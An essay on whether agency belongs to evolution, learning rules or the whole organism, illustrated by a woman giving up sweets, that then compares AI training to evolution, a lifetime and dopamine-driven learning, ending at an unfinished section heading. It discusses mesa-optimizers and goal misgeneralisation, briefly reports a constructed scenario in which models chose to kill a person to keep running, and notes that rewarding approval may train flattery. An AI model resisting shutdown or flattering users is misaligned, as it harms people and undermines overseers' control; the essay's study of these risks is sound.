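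## Does agency belong to evolution, the learning rule, the organism or none of them?

Suppose a woman called Ruth has eaten sweets every evening for years. Her dentist shows her an X-ray with three cavities, and she decides to give up sweets. That evening she wants one as usual but leaves the bag in the cupboard. Natural selection favoured ancestors of hers who liked sugar, dopamine helped strengthen the synapses behind her habit, and her prefrontal cortex helps her keep to her decision.

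| Level | What changes at this level | What it represents | What would make Ruth eat fewer sweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How common gene variants for liking sugar are | Nothing | Many generations in which people who liked sugar left fewer children |
| The learning rule | The strengths of Ruth's synapses | At most, the reward she expects and the error in that expectation | Sweets that kept turning out worse than expected |
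| A trained circuit | Its activity from moment to moment | Recent events and the likely results of actions | A new cue or outcome, within seconds |
| Ruth | Her beliefs and plans | Sweets, her teeth and her decision | Bad news from the dentist |

On Wednesday the dentist phones to say that the X-ray was another patient's, and Ruth opens the bag. Her genes are the same as on Monday. She has eaten no sweets since Sunday, so none has turned out better or worse than she expected. Circuits in her brain must have changed as she listened, but to predict what she will do next, we need to know what the dentist told her and what she wants. This is like outcome devaluation in reverse, since she stops avoiding sweets when her reason for it has gone, before she has tasted one.

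### Evolution as a designer

The best argument for treating evolution as the agent is that organisms fit their surroundings as if someone had designed them to spread their genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) defends the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of people as survival machines for their genes. Dennett considers it uncontroversial that the process which designed human bodies tracks the "interests" of genes first, and thinks people can reasonably dispute only how much this matters.

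But "interests" is a figure of speech here. Nothing in natural selection represents sugar, teeth or the number of Ruth's descendants, and selection can't prepare for anything. Suppose sweets made next year will contain a chemical that makes people infertile. Someone who read about it could stop eating sweets today, but selection could have an effect only after people who ate them had left fewer children.

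Selection tries out many variants, whereas Ruth has one life and has to correct her course as she goes. *Selection vs Control* proposes dividing optimizers into two kinds, selection and control, and questions why the original discussion of mesa-optimizers covered only selection. Evolution can be very good at producing well-adapted animals without doing anything like what Ruth does when she changes her mind, so it is at most an as-if agent.

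### Can evolution explain agency?

Evolution might help explain why there are agents even if it isn't one, but *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that it can't do so by itself. One explanation of why Ruth finds sugar rewarding is that her body has to keep certain quantities, such as her blood sugar, within limits, and those limits evolved. But natural selection can begin only when there are already individuals that maintain themselves and reproduce, so it can't explain where that kind of individual first came from.

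The paper looks for a better starting point in chemistry. A candle flame burns out because it uses up the wax that keeps it alight. The theory of autogenesis describes a simple structure, something like a virus that needs no host, in which two chemical processes keep each other going. In one, molecules speed up one another's production. In the other, molecules assemble into a container. The first process produces material for the container, which keeps that process from running unchecked. If the structure is damaged, the two processes can rebuild it. It can succeed or fail at lasting, by a standard that doesn't depend on a designer or an observer. By contrast, the paper holds that a program whose reward comes from an engineer has only the engineer's goals, and that rewarding it for curiosity as well just adds another of them.

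This is a good reason not to treat evolution as the ultimate source of goals, but a weaker reason to think that every agent must be trying to maintain itself. People on hunger strike are clearly acting for a reason when they knowingly harm their bodies for a political aim. Their bodies still maintain themselves, though, so they are not a counterexample to the view that an agent needs such a body. The paper claims only that self-maintenance is necessary for agency, and accepts that much more is needed to explain human agency.

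### What the learning rule aims at

Reinforcement learning uses the word "agent" constantly, but Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment and none of an agent. They also think it would be a mistake to treat one algorithm, such as the learning rule in DQN, as the standard model of an agent.

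The learning rule V ← V + αδ doesn't contain a preference for more reward. Its function is to make V, the estimate of future reward, more accurate. The rule would work just as well in an animal that always chose the option with the lowest estimate, and that animal would use its accurate estimates to avoid reward. Whether an animal seeks reward therefore depends on how the estimates control its choices.

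Other versions of the standard dopamine account include a direction, because a positive error strengthens the action that came before it. This gives us more reason to say that the rule works towards reward, but the rule can't try a different method when the usual one fails. For example, when rats press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, the rule keeps strengthening the pressing even though no food arrives.

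This kind of learning also didn't directly produce Ruth's decision on Monday. Her stored value for eating sweets was as high after the dentist's appointment as before, which is why she still craved them. Earlier learning had presumably shaped the circuits she used to make the decision, but the goals a circuit serves need not be goals of the rule that helped build it.

### The steered optimizer

Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, separates the source of an animal's goals from whatever pursues them. The mesa-optimizers in *Risks from Learned Optimization* come from a process that searches through many possible algorithms. In a steered optimizer, the learning algorithm is there from the start and runs for a whole lifetime. A separate system monitors it and sends it rewards or other signals. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with a learner centred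 on the neocortex and a steering system in other, largely older parts. He adds that the brain is also a mesa-optimizer, because evolution searched through designs for the whole brain.

Steering can give an animal goals that could not be on a fixed, inherited list. If a newborn's cortex has to build its concepts from experience, it has no concept of fudge, so genes can't list fudge as a goal. But they can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue. The first time Ruth tastes fudge, this circuit sends a reward, and her cortex learns that fudge caused it. She now has a goal of getting more, and may plan a trip to a different shop to buy it. Byrnes finds it "a bit creepy" that a signal can give someone a goal.

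A learner that understands its own steering can also avoid it. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because they know it would make them want more, and they don't want to have that desire. He compares this to a brain designed by an all-powerful alien that wants people to take the drug. The alien's mechanism works on anyone who tries the drug, but someone who understands the mechanism can escape it by never trying the drug. Ruth does something similar when she walks home along a street without a sweet shop.

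In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate reward circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the same division between a learning system and a mostly hardwired one that sets its goals. If Byrnes is right, Ruth's wish to keep her teeth also comes from these circuits, perhaps through her dislike of pain. Her struggle in front of the cupboard would then be between two desires she had learned through her reward circuits.

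The word "indirectly" makes this claim hard to test, since almost any desire has some connection to past rewards. A more testable version would predict that people with different innate rewards develop different goals from the same experiences.

The steering system is a poor candidate for the agent, even if all of Ruth's goals come from it. Like the fixed evaluation networks in Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures, it evaluates events by inherited standards. It has no concept of a dentist and doesn't plan. The learner does the planning, although it would have no goals to plan for without the steering system.

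It is less clear which of the two Ruth should identify with, because people sometimes side with their innate reactions and sometimes against them. A commenter on Byrnes's post thought of the steering as their "true values". If they expected to love eating an endless supply of some wonderful cake but it felt empty, they would trust that feeling over their prediction. Byrnes asked whether they would eat the cake if it contained a tiny robot that replaced the feeling of emptiness with one of fulfilment, and they said no. Byrnes would want to keep trying to make the world a better place even if it stopped feeling worthwhile, but wouldn't mind if he stopped enjoying chocolate.

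### Choosing a goal

On Byrnes's account, Ruth can get new goals when steering signals teach her to want something. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes a way for a learner to choose its own goals. The learner picks a goal, then gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. It picks the goal using a subjective function, a measure of how good a goal is that depends on the learner's own state. His main candidate for this function is expected prediction error, the total of the reward prediction errors the learner can expect while pursuing the goal.

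Suppose that Ruth thinks she has a 0.2 chance of going a month without sweets. Halfway through she raises this to 0.7, and in the end she succeeds. If we ignore discounting, her two errors are 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which add up to 0.8. The halfway estimate cancels out, leaving the final result minus her first estimate, 1 − 0.2. In general,

U = V − V̂

where V is the goal's true value to her, V̂ is her estimate of it at the start, and U is the expected prediction error. If her true chance of lasting the month is 0.5, then U = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

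Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, in which α is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the learner gives to value itself (this α is not the learning rate). The table uses invented numbers and α = 0.25.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a sweet tonight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Go a month without sweets | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Never taste sugar again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

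Ruth chooses the month without sweets. A learner that cared only about value would choose the sweet and keep choosing it. Once Ruth can easily last a month and knows it, U falls to 0 and other goals become more attractive. Under this model, a learner therefore favours goals that are neither too easy nor too hard.

Gershman supports the idea with experiments on children aged four and five. When adults asked them to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach, but when adults invited them to play a game of getting a pencil, the children tended to jump for the high ones. In a similar task, they walked straight to a box of stickers when told to fetch them, but most followed a spiral path on the floor when told to play. In play, they chose an inefficient goal and then pursued it efficiently. These results fit Gershman's model, but they also fit other theories in which children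 look for chances to learn.

A more basic difficulty with the model is that Ruth can't work out U by subtraction, because if she knew V, her estimate V̂ would already be correct. She would have to learn from experience which kinds of goals tend to go better than she expects. Also, in the model, a month without sweets is attractive because it would be a pleasant surprise, not because it would be good for her teeth. The model may explain why a man visited 46,495 pubs to set a world record better than it explains why Ruth listened to her dentist. If people are drawn to pleasant surprises, they presumably didn't choose to be. But two people who inherited the same standard could still choose different goals, because their estimates would differ.

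Gershman's discussion of addiction shows that choosing a goal can be separated from pursuing it. He cites a 1985 study in which daily heroin users spent about $36 a day on the drug and organised their working lives to pay for it. He suggests that the drug takes control of which goals people choose but leaves them able to plan. Someone like this is clearly an agent when finding the money, even if they wish they had a different goal.

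### A circuit or a whole person?

Ruth's craving and her decision probably depend on partly different circuits, so we might say that her striatum wants the sweet and her prefrontal cortex wants healthy teeth. A trained circuit can come to serve something other than what its training rewarded, as the network did in the simulation of the rats' levers. But the animal experiments have not identified a circuit with a goal of its own.

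The case for the whole person is stronger. Ruth's circuits share one mouth, so she can't both eat the sweet and leave it, and her choice affects the same blood and teeth whichever circuit determines it. Most of her organs and behaviours help to keep this one body alive. She can also notice the conflict and respond to it, such as by giving the bag to a neighbour.

An organism's choices may fail the economist's test of fitting a single ranking. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* argues that living things often treat their needs as limits to stay within, not as quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death at or below 10 per cent. One field offers 10 units of food with a 20 per cent risk, and another offers 4 units with no risk. The animal does best by choosing between them at random with equal chances, which gives an average of 7 units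 and a risk of exactly 10 per cent. However the two fields are scored, this random choice cannot score higher than both, because its expected score is always halfway between theirs. It would be odd to conclude that the animal is not an agent, so the example counts more against the strict economic concept of agency than against the animal's agency.

### What remains when one level stops?

We can also compare the levels by asking how Ruth's behaviour would change if one of them stopped working. If natural selection stopped tomorrow, because everyone had exactly two surviving children, she would still be standing in front of the cupboard for the same reasons. Selection helped make her the way she is, but she doesn't need it to act.

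Brain damage can come close to stopping one kind of learning. In *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) describe a man known as K.C., who lost much of his hippocampus and some nearby tissue after a motorcycle accident in 1981. He couldn't remember any event from his own life. When a psychologist asked what he would be doing the next day, he couldn't imagine it and described his mind as "blank".

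Craver and colleagues report that K.C. cared about later rewards and took delays into account. He chose between smaller rewards now and rewards of $100 or $2,000 after delays of up to ten years, and he was willing to wait if the later reward was large enough. His choices fell well within the range of people without amnesia. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored very low on living for present pleasure and high on concern for the future. He also knew that present actions can change the future but not the past. These results count against the conclusion of some researchers that people like K.C. live in a permanent present, since he should then have cared little about later rewards or ignored delays altogether.

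K.C. could therefore weigh present against future rewards without remembering his past or imagining his future. But he could still learn some things. He described his personality as calm and quiet, which was true only after the accident, so he must have learned something about himself since then. He also kept most of the general knowledge he had gained before it. His case shows that acting for reasons doesn't require memories of particular events, but it doesn't show that learning is unnecessary.

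Amnesia does take away some ways of influencing one's own choices. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes a study in which people imagined spending a future reward. This made healthy people more willing to wait for it, but not people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus. If Ruth had K.C.'s injury, she could still refuse a sweet because she knows that sugar damages teeth. But she would have trouble picturing herself in the dentist's chair to strengthen her resolve, and might need a note on the cupboard to remind her that she had given up sweets.

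Damage to a trained circuit can impair goal-directed action more, as it does in rats that lose the prelimbic cortex. This doesn't make the circuit the agent, just as Ruth's need for her heart doesn't mean that her heart gave up sweets. If her prefrontal cortex were kept alive in a dish, it might still produce patterns of activity, but it would have no teeth to protect by refusing sweets.

### Does a goal belong to whatever produced it?

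Someone might accept all this and still deny that Ruth's goals are really hers:

1. Ruth likes sugar because this liking helped her ancestors' genes to spread.
2. If one thing designs another to serve a purpose, the purpose belongs to the designer.
3. So when Ruth eats sweets, she is pursuing her genes' purpose and not her own.

Step 2 is the weak point. Suppose parents push their daughter into medicine because they want a doctor in the family, and she grows to love treating patients. Her parents' ambition explains how she came to have this goal, but the goal is hers, and she would keep it if they changed their minds. The step is even less convincing for evolution, which has purposes for Ruth to serve only in the as-if sense. Dennett traces the origin of all meaning and purpose to natural selection. On that view, an origin in selection can't make a purpose unreal, because then no purpose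 would be real.

We can test the argument by changing only the origin of Ruth's liking for sugar. Suppose it came from a new mutation that selection had never favoured. It would then have no evolved function, but she would want sweets just as much and could give them up just as easily, so the liking would still be hers.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* offers a different basis for ownership. A living thing has to maintain itself, and this gives it a standard that nobody had to supply. That standard fits Ruth's wish to keep her teeth, but fits less well with her wish for sweets, which damage them. Yet both wishes are hers, which is why the conflict between them is difficult.

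The origin of a goal can still be a reason to reconsider it. If Ruth found out that the manufacturer had put a drug in the sweets to cause cravings, she might stop trusting the craving and feel that it was less her own. The imaginary cake with a robot in it is similarly unappealing because it would change what people want without giving them a reason. Evolution also gave Ruth her liking for sugar without giving her reasons, but now that she knows this, she can decide how much weight to give it. This ability is better evidence that a goal is hers than any fact about where it came from.

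### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Perhaps there is no single correct answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent always depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of choices that an observer has to make first. They start from four common conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition requires a choice.

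- **Boundary.** If a note on the cupboard reminds Ruth of her decision, we can count the note as part of the system that refuses the sweet or as part of its surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Researchers can look for agents in a diagram of causes and effects, but whether they find one may depend on which variables they put in it.
- **Goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. And a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action then does equally well.
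- **Adaptation.** If Ruth always eats sweets when her teeth are healthy and never when they are not, we can say that she adapts to the news or that she follows one fixed rule.

Gershman's model is another example of the first choice. A mathematician can treat an animal's stomach, and therefore its hunger, as part of the environment, even though hunger seems to be inside the animal. More generally, Gershman notes that any model in which a learner chooses its goals can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a larger set of states. Both versions make the same predictions, but the learner chooses its own goals only in the first.

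Abel and colleagues are right that we can't settle these questions by observing behaviour alone, but calling the choices arbitrary goes too far if it means that all frames are equally good. They suggest that we could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains. Saying that a rock wants to be a rock adds nothing to what we already know about the rock. If we say that Ruth wants healthy teeth, we can predict what she will do after the dentist's phone call, and that she will brush more carefully and perhaps ask about fluoride. Abel and colleagues present their case as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work.

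An observer's choices can also affect some answers without affecting all of them. Observers on a train and on the platform measure different speeds for a passenger, but they agree on whether two passengers bump into each other. We can look for similar agreement here by checking whether different concepts of an agent give the same verdicts on evolution, the learning rule and the organism.

| Concept of an agent | Natural selection | The learning rule | A trained prefrontal circuit | Ruth |
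|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No, the change happens to a population | Only the neurons that carry it out | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligent | Only in a loose sense | Only the neurons that carry it out | Yes | Yes |
| Rational | Sometimes, as if | No, it doesn't choose between options | Possibly | Roughly |
| Butlin's | No | No, an inborn rule is not learned | Possibly | Yes |
| Intentional | No | No | No good evidence | Yes |

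The answer doesn't depend much on which concept of agency we choose. Ruth qualifies as an agent under every concept except perhaps a strict version of the economist's, which would exclude most other people too. Natural selection never qualifies as more than an as-if agent. The neurons that carry out the learning rule pass only the tests that a thermostat also passes.

Whether the prefrontal circuit is an agent depends on the definition of agency. It is an agent if sensing and responding is enough, and it may be one by Butlin's standard if it learned its responses from their later consequences. If an agent must have desires of its own, the circuit is not one unless someone finds evidence that it has them. Much of the disagreement about whether the brain contains a second agent is therefore about what the word "agent" means, which more recordings from the prefrontal cortex won't settle.

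Knowing which nerve signals moved Ruth's hand on Wednesday would not by itself tell us that she would have left the bag alone if the dentist hadn't called. We also need to know why she had given up sweets, and that reason belonged to Ruth, not to natural selection, the learning rule or any circuit in her brain. So even if nerve signals and muscle contractions explain every movement of her hand, it doesn't follow that none of the levels is an agent.

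## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution, and which to a lifetime?

Natural selection gave Ruth her liking for sugar, but she learned to want fudge by tasting it. Anyone who uses people as a guide to what AI systems might want has to decide which of these two processes AI training resembles. The choice affects what we should expect of AI systems, because human goals often have little to do with leaving descendants but usually have some connection to what people have found rewarding.

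Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In the second stage, it learns from rewards for good answers or completed tasks. Both stages rely on gradient descent, an algorithm that calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its results, then adjusts the weights to improve those results. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The table shows three ways of matching this process to biology.

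| In animals | Evolution mapping | Lifetime mapping | Prefrontal mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | The engineers who write the code | The engineers who write the code |
| Inborn learning rules and rewards | Part of what training produces | The code | The code |
| Slow learning through synapses | Anything the model learns after training | Training | Training, in the role of dopamine |
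| Fast learning by prefrontal activity | Anything the model learns after training | No separate counterpart | The running model's adjustments to its input |

### Training as evolution

Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the evolution mapping in 2019, with natural selection as the base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers. People who use this mapping often argue from contraception:

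1. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants.
2. For most of human history sex led to children, so selection favoured people who wanted sex.
3. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and many choose to.
4. Selection by one criterion therefore produced minds with a different aim, and the difference mattered little until conditions changed.
5. Training also selects by a criterion, so a trained model might have a different aim that shows only in new conditions.

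Hubinger and colleagues argue that this could be dangerous because, once training ends, a mesa-optimizer's choices depend on its own objective rather than the criterion used to train it. In unfamiliar conditions, it might keep its skills but use them for the wrong purpose. They offer evolution mainly as an illustration and "to some extent" as an existence proof, which would show that the objective and the training criterion can differ, but not how often they do.

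Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match ours, however developers train it, and compared this to the difficulty of predicting that humans would evolve to enjoy ice cream. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes and criticises this passage.

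A character in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* defends comparing AI training to evolution because human evolution is our only example of an outer process producing a general intelligence. The character accepts that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but doesn't think the differences affect the lesson. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* gives the comparison some mathematical support. It points out that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Gradient descent would then be a much more efficient way to calculate the same kind of step. But changing genes can affect goals quite differently from changing a network's weights, because genes influence most human goals only through years of development and learning.

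### Training as a lifetime

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, prefers to compare AI training to a person's lifetime. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of mental tasks as people can.) He compares the human genome to the code for training a program to play Pac-Man, a person's lifetime of learning to the training, an adult to the trained player, and evolution to the engineers who wrote the code.

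He defines the evolution analogy by three ingredients and argues that AGI will lack at least one of them:

- **An outer and an inner algorithm.** People run an automated search, such as gradient descent, and it finds another algorithm.
- **The outer algorithm as lead designer.** The search works out how the inner algorithm operates, perhaps in a way that people can't understand. Adjusting a few settings in code that people wrote doesn't count.
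- **The inner algorithm as the AGI.** The inner algorithm can work without the search, just as people can answer a hard question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

Byrnes's first reason is the history of engineering. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't run an automated search through many generations of body plans. Likewise, people invented and programmed every learning algorithm that was well known in 2021.

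He also thinks automated search suits algorithms that take little computing power to run but are too complicated for people to write. A program that labels pictures, for example, can process thousands of images a second but has to capture countless details of how things look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles but can run for weeks on a supercomputer. If each test took two weeks, testing a million candidate learning algorithms one after another would take about 38,000 years.

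Finally, a person keeps learning while thinking about a problem, and what they learn in the first few minutes may be essential to the next few. Byrnes thinks an adult whose learning algorithm had stopped would be like an amnesiac. If AGI works the same way, it will need its outer algorithm to keep running while people use it.

Language models have become a difficult case for this argument. Gradient descent, rather than a human designer, produced the procedures by which they learn from their input, and their weights stay fixed while they use them. Byrnes accepted in 2021 that the language model GPT-3 was a learning algorithm in a sense, but doubted that it was the right kind for AGI. According to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, such models were writing 90 per cent of the company's lines of code by early 2026. Automated searches have also found some useful learning rules. Today's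 AI therefore has more of the three ingredients than Byrnes expected.

His point about lasting knowledge is harder to dismiss. In a 2023 comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he imagined locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new training data. A model with fixed weights can make discoveries too, but it can build on them later only if someone puts them back into its input or trains it again.

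Byrnes was arguing about how people will build AGI, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate how two objectives can diverge, so someone could accept both arguments. Byrnes expects very difficult problems with the goals of AI systems under either mapping, and says he has no idea which would make AGI easier to build safely.

### What natural selection adjusted

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that natural selection shaped people's learning rules and reward circuits, and each person's brain then learned from its own surroundings. Pope therefore treats someone who grew up 50,000 years ago and someone who grows up today as different "training runs", and concludes that human behaviour isn't an example of a trained system going wrong in new conditions. Similarly, if an engineer trained one network on chess and a fresh copy on poker,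 the difference between them wouldn't show that the chess network had changed its aims.

On this account, contraception differs from the maze example in which all the doors are red. In the maze example, one system learns to reach doors and then enters a new maze with the same weights. People who use contraception grew up in a world that already had it. Their inborn rewards never tracked the number of their descendants, so we should expect a gap between their goals and their fitness.

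Midler and Vazquez (2026) similarly describe evolution as setting the starting state from which a network learns. One example is the simulated networks that evolved to learn faster without performing any better at the start. But selection can also build behaviour more directly, as it did with burrowing in deer mice, so Pope's description fits learned human goals better than it fits animal behaviour in general.

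Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument against Yudkowsky and Soares. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learned in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They think this makes the results of training much more predictable than those of evolution. For example, if children grow up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, we can predict that they will probably think so too.

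Pope mainly disputes a prediction about AI's abilities, not its goals. Some safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which AI's abilities suddenly grow much faster than training had been improving them, as humanity's did after millions of years of slow evolution. Pope explains humanity's sudden growth with a rough calculation. A brain that updates twice a second for 20 years makes more than 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while natural selection takes one step. Before culture, almost everything a generation had learned was lost when its members died. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as it does through genes.

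AI developers don't delete a learner after a billion learning steps and only one change to its design, so Pope sees no comparable wasted learning that AI could start to use. But he thinks AI could speed up its own progress by helping with AI research.

### Is evolution still evidence?

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that evolution must provide some evidence. If people had turned out to care mainly about their genetic fitness, we would have become more optimistic about AI, so learning that they don't should make us less optimistic.

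That is correct, but the effect may be tiny. Suppose the probability of finding a gap between human goals and fitness is 0.99 if training methods in general tend to produce such gaps. If they don't, suppose it is still 0.90, because evolution works so indirectly. Finding the gap then favours the pessimistic view by a factor of only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, whereas finding no gap would have favoured the optimistic view by a factor of 0.10/0.01 = 10. The figures are invented, but they show how evolution could be only weak evidence for the pessimistic view.

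The *Response* makes a better objection while accepting Pope's claim that each generation is a fresh training run. If a learner's goals depend so heavily on its surroundings, then an AI system's goals may depend just as heavily on the details of its training. Developers keep changing their data and methods, so a new model may not have the same goals as the last one.

Direct control over the weights doesn't remove this difficulty. Gradient descent can adjust each weight as finely as we like, but in the mazes with red doors, a system that seeks doors earns the same rewards as one that seeks red things. Barnett and colleagues' example of lending works because the children's culture taught them about lending, so it is weaker evidence of how they would judge something their upbringing didn't cover.

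Engineers have an advantage over natural selection here, because they can add mazes with blue doors to the training before they release the system, provided they realise that colour might matter. Natural selection could not have adapted our ancestors' genes to contraception before it existed.

### Training as dopamine

In the prefrontal mapping, training slowly adjusts a model's weights, as dopamine is supposed to adjust synapses in the prefrontal cortex. The running model learns quickly through changes in its activity. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei recalls an early language model that could continue a list of houses' sizes and prices. For example, if houses of 50, 80 and 100 square metres cost $150,000, $240,000 and $300,000, the pattern gives $360,000 for 120 square metres. The model hadn't seen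 the exact numbers in its list during training and wasn't very accurate, but it had picked up the pattern from its input.

Wang and colleagues' bandit networks also learned in this way, with frozen weights. But the match with the brain is only approximate. Pre-training uses no reward signal and only corrects predictions, so it is more like Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model, in which the cortex learns to predict observations. The prefrontal cortex is also part of a brain whose other parts already handle vision, movement and hunger, whereas a language model starts from random weights.

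Amodei doesn't think any stage of AI training matches a biological one exactly. People are born with much of their brain's organisation in place, and they never encounter the trillions of words that a language model trains on. He therefore places both pre-training and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning, where a model learns from its input, somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning.

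Patel wasn't fully satisfied, and asked why companies spend so much on training models to use particular programs, such as the messaging app Slack, if models can pick up new skills from their input. Amodei replied that the aim is to train a model on enough different tasks that it can handle new ones, not to teach it every skill separately.

### Breeding and imitation

Developers also choose what a model trains on and what earns a reward, which makes them a little like dog breeders. The 2026 post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* develops this comparison. Breeders selected dogs for how they behaved around people, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. So selection can produce animals that suit someone else's purposes, at least in the conditions they were bred in. The post doesn't claim that selection would be enough for a much more intelligent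 dog, which might try to create an ideal world for dogs instead of people.

Breeders have to wait for useful variations to appear, while gradient descent changes all the weights at once. A model can also represent an idea such as "what people want from a companion", which a dog's genes can't. However, the post accepts that a model may understand what its developers want without wanting it. Developers can also reward the wrong thing. If users enjoy flattery and developers reward the model for user approval, training may produce a model that encourages someone's delusions.

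The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubts that animals are a good guide to AI models at all. In a 2025 interview that Willison quotes, he said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals because they train models on human writing. Similarly, Amodei holds in an essay quoted by Lockwood that models get many humanlike motivations from pre-training. None of the three mappings includes this influence of human writing. The closest biological equivalent is culture, but a child who learns from other people already has needs of its own, and a model with random weights does not.

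### Point by point

| | Natural selection | A human lifetime | Training a language model | A running language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common gene variants are | Strengths of synapses | Weights | Activity |
| What carries over | Genes, but not what an animal learned | Memories and skills, and after death only what others have learned from the person | All the weights, which engineers can copy exactly | Nothing, unless someone stores it |
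| How often feedback comes | About once a generation | From moment to moment | After each batch of examples | Whenever new input arrives |
| Does it continue during use? | Yes, over generations | Yes | Usually not | Yes, within one task or conversation |
| Is there a body to keep alive? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What sets the standard of success? | Survival and reproduction | Largely inborn rewards | Developers | Earlier training |

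The comparison between training and evolution is weakest in how much information carries over. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹² bits, about 270 times as many, and the running model contains all of them. Training directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, with nothing like the genomic bottleneck in between. Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Patel drew a similar contrast in 2025. Patel thinks evolution comes closer than pre-training to finding a way of learning, because evolution has to compress everything into DNA.

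The lifetime mapping does better on this point and on the frequency of feedback, but worse on whether learning continues during use. Ruth's synapses were still changing when the dentist phoned, whereas a language model's weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation. The prefrontal mapping fits this best because it separates learning through weights from learning through activity.

Whichever mapping we use, a language model has no body. Byrnes points out that an AGI would not need to regulate a heart rate or fear spiders, so he expects engineers to ignore most of the brain's reward system and write their own. We therefore can't assume that a model wants to survive just because animals do.

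A model might still act to preserve itself for other reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an imaginary scenario that Anthropic constructed, in which several models chose to kill a person to keep themselves running. They take this as a sign of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues find it distinctly human. A model might behave this way because it has learned from human writing, or because it can't finish its task if someone shuts it down, and we can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

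### Which conclusions about goals survive?

| Possible conclusion | Evolution mapping | Lifetime mapping | Prefrontal mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system's aims may differ from what its training rewarded | Yes, as people want sex without children | Yes, as people refuse a drug they know they would enjoy | Yes, since fast learning may follow a signal that only went along with reward |
| The difference may stay hidden until conditions change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
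| Its aims will have little to do with what its training rewarded | Some support | Little support, since most human desires have some link to past rewards | No support, since training fits the fast learning to its tasks |
| Its aims will stay the same during use | No, since people's goals change as they learn | Only if its learning stops | Not necessarily, since new input can change what it pursues |

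The first two conclusions hold under every mapping. They don't need support from biology, because the mazes with red doors show how such a difference could arise. Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim, that a trained system's preferences are almost impossible to predict, depends much more on the evolution mapping. If training is more like a lifetime, we can predict more of those preferences from the rewards and the data, though not all of them. The engineers who chose a reward for sweetness might not have foreseen Ruth's trip across town for fudge, but they would have expected her to like sweet things.

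The lifetime and prefrontal mappings also change the answer to whose purposes a system serves. Natural selection had a purpose for Ruth only in the as-if sense, but developers actually want their models to do certain things, so a model can have a function that someone intended. We can't infer from this whether the model has the same goal, just as we can't infer from the parents' wish for a doctor in the family why their daughter treats patients.

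## Do AI systems with learned ways of learning resemble the brain in what matters for agency?

Three kinds of AI system resemble the brain more than an ordinary trained program such as DQN does, because an earlier process shaped how they learn as well as what they do. Some networks get their plasticity from simulated evolution, some programs use learning rules found by an automated search, and language models can learn from a prompt without changing their weights. If learning to learn matters for agency, these systems should be better candidates for it than DQN.

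### Networks that inherit their plasticity

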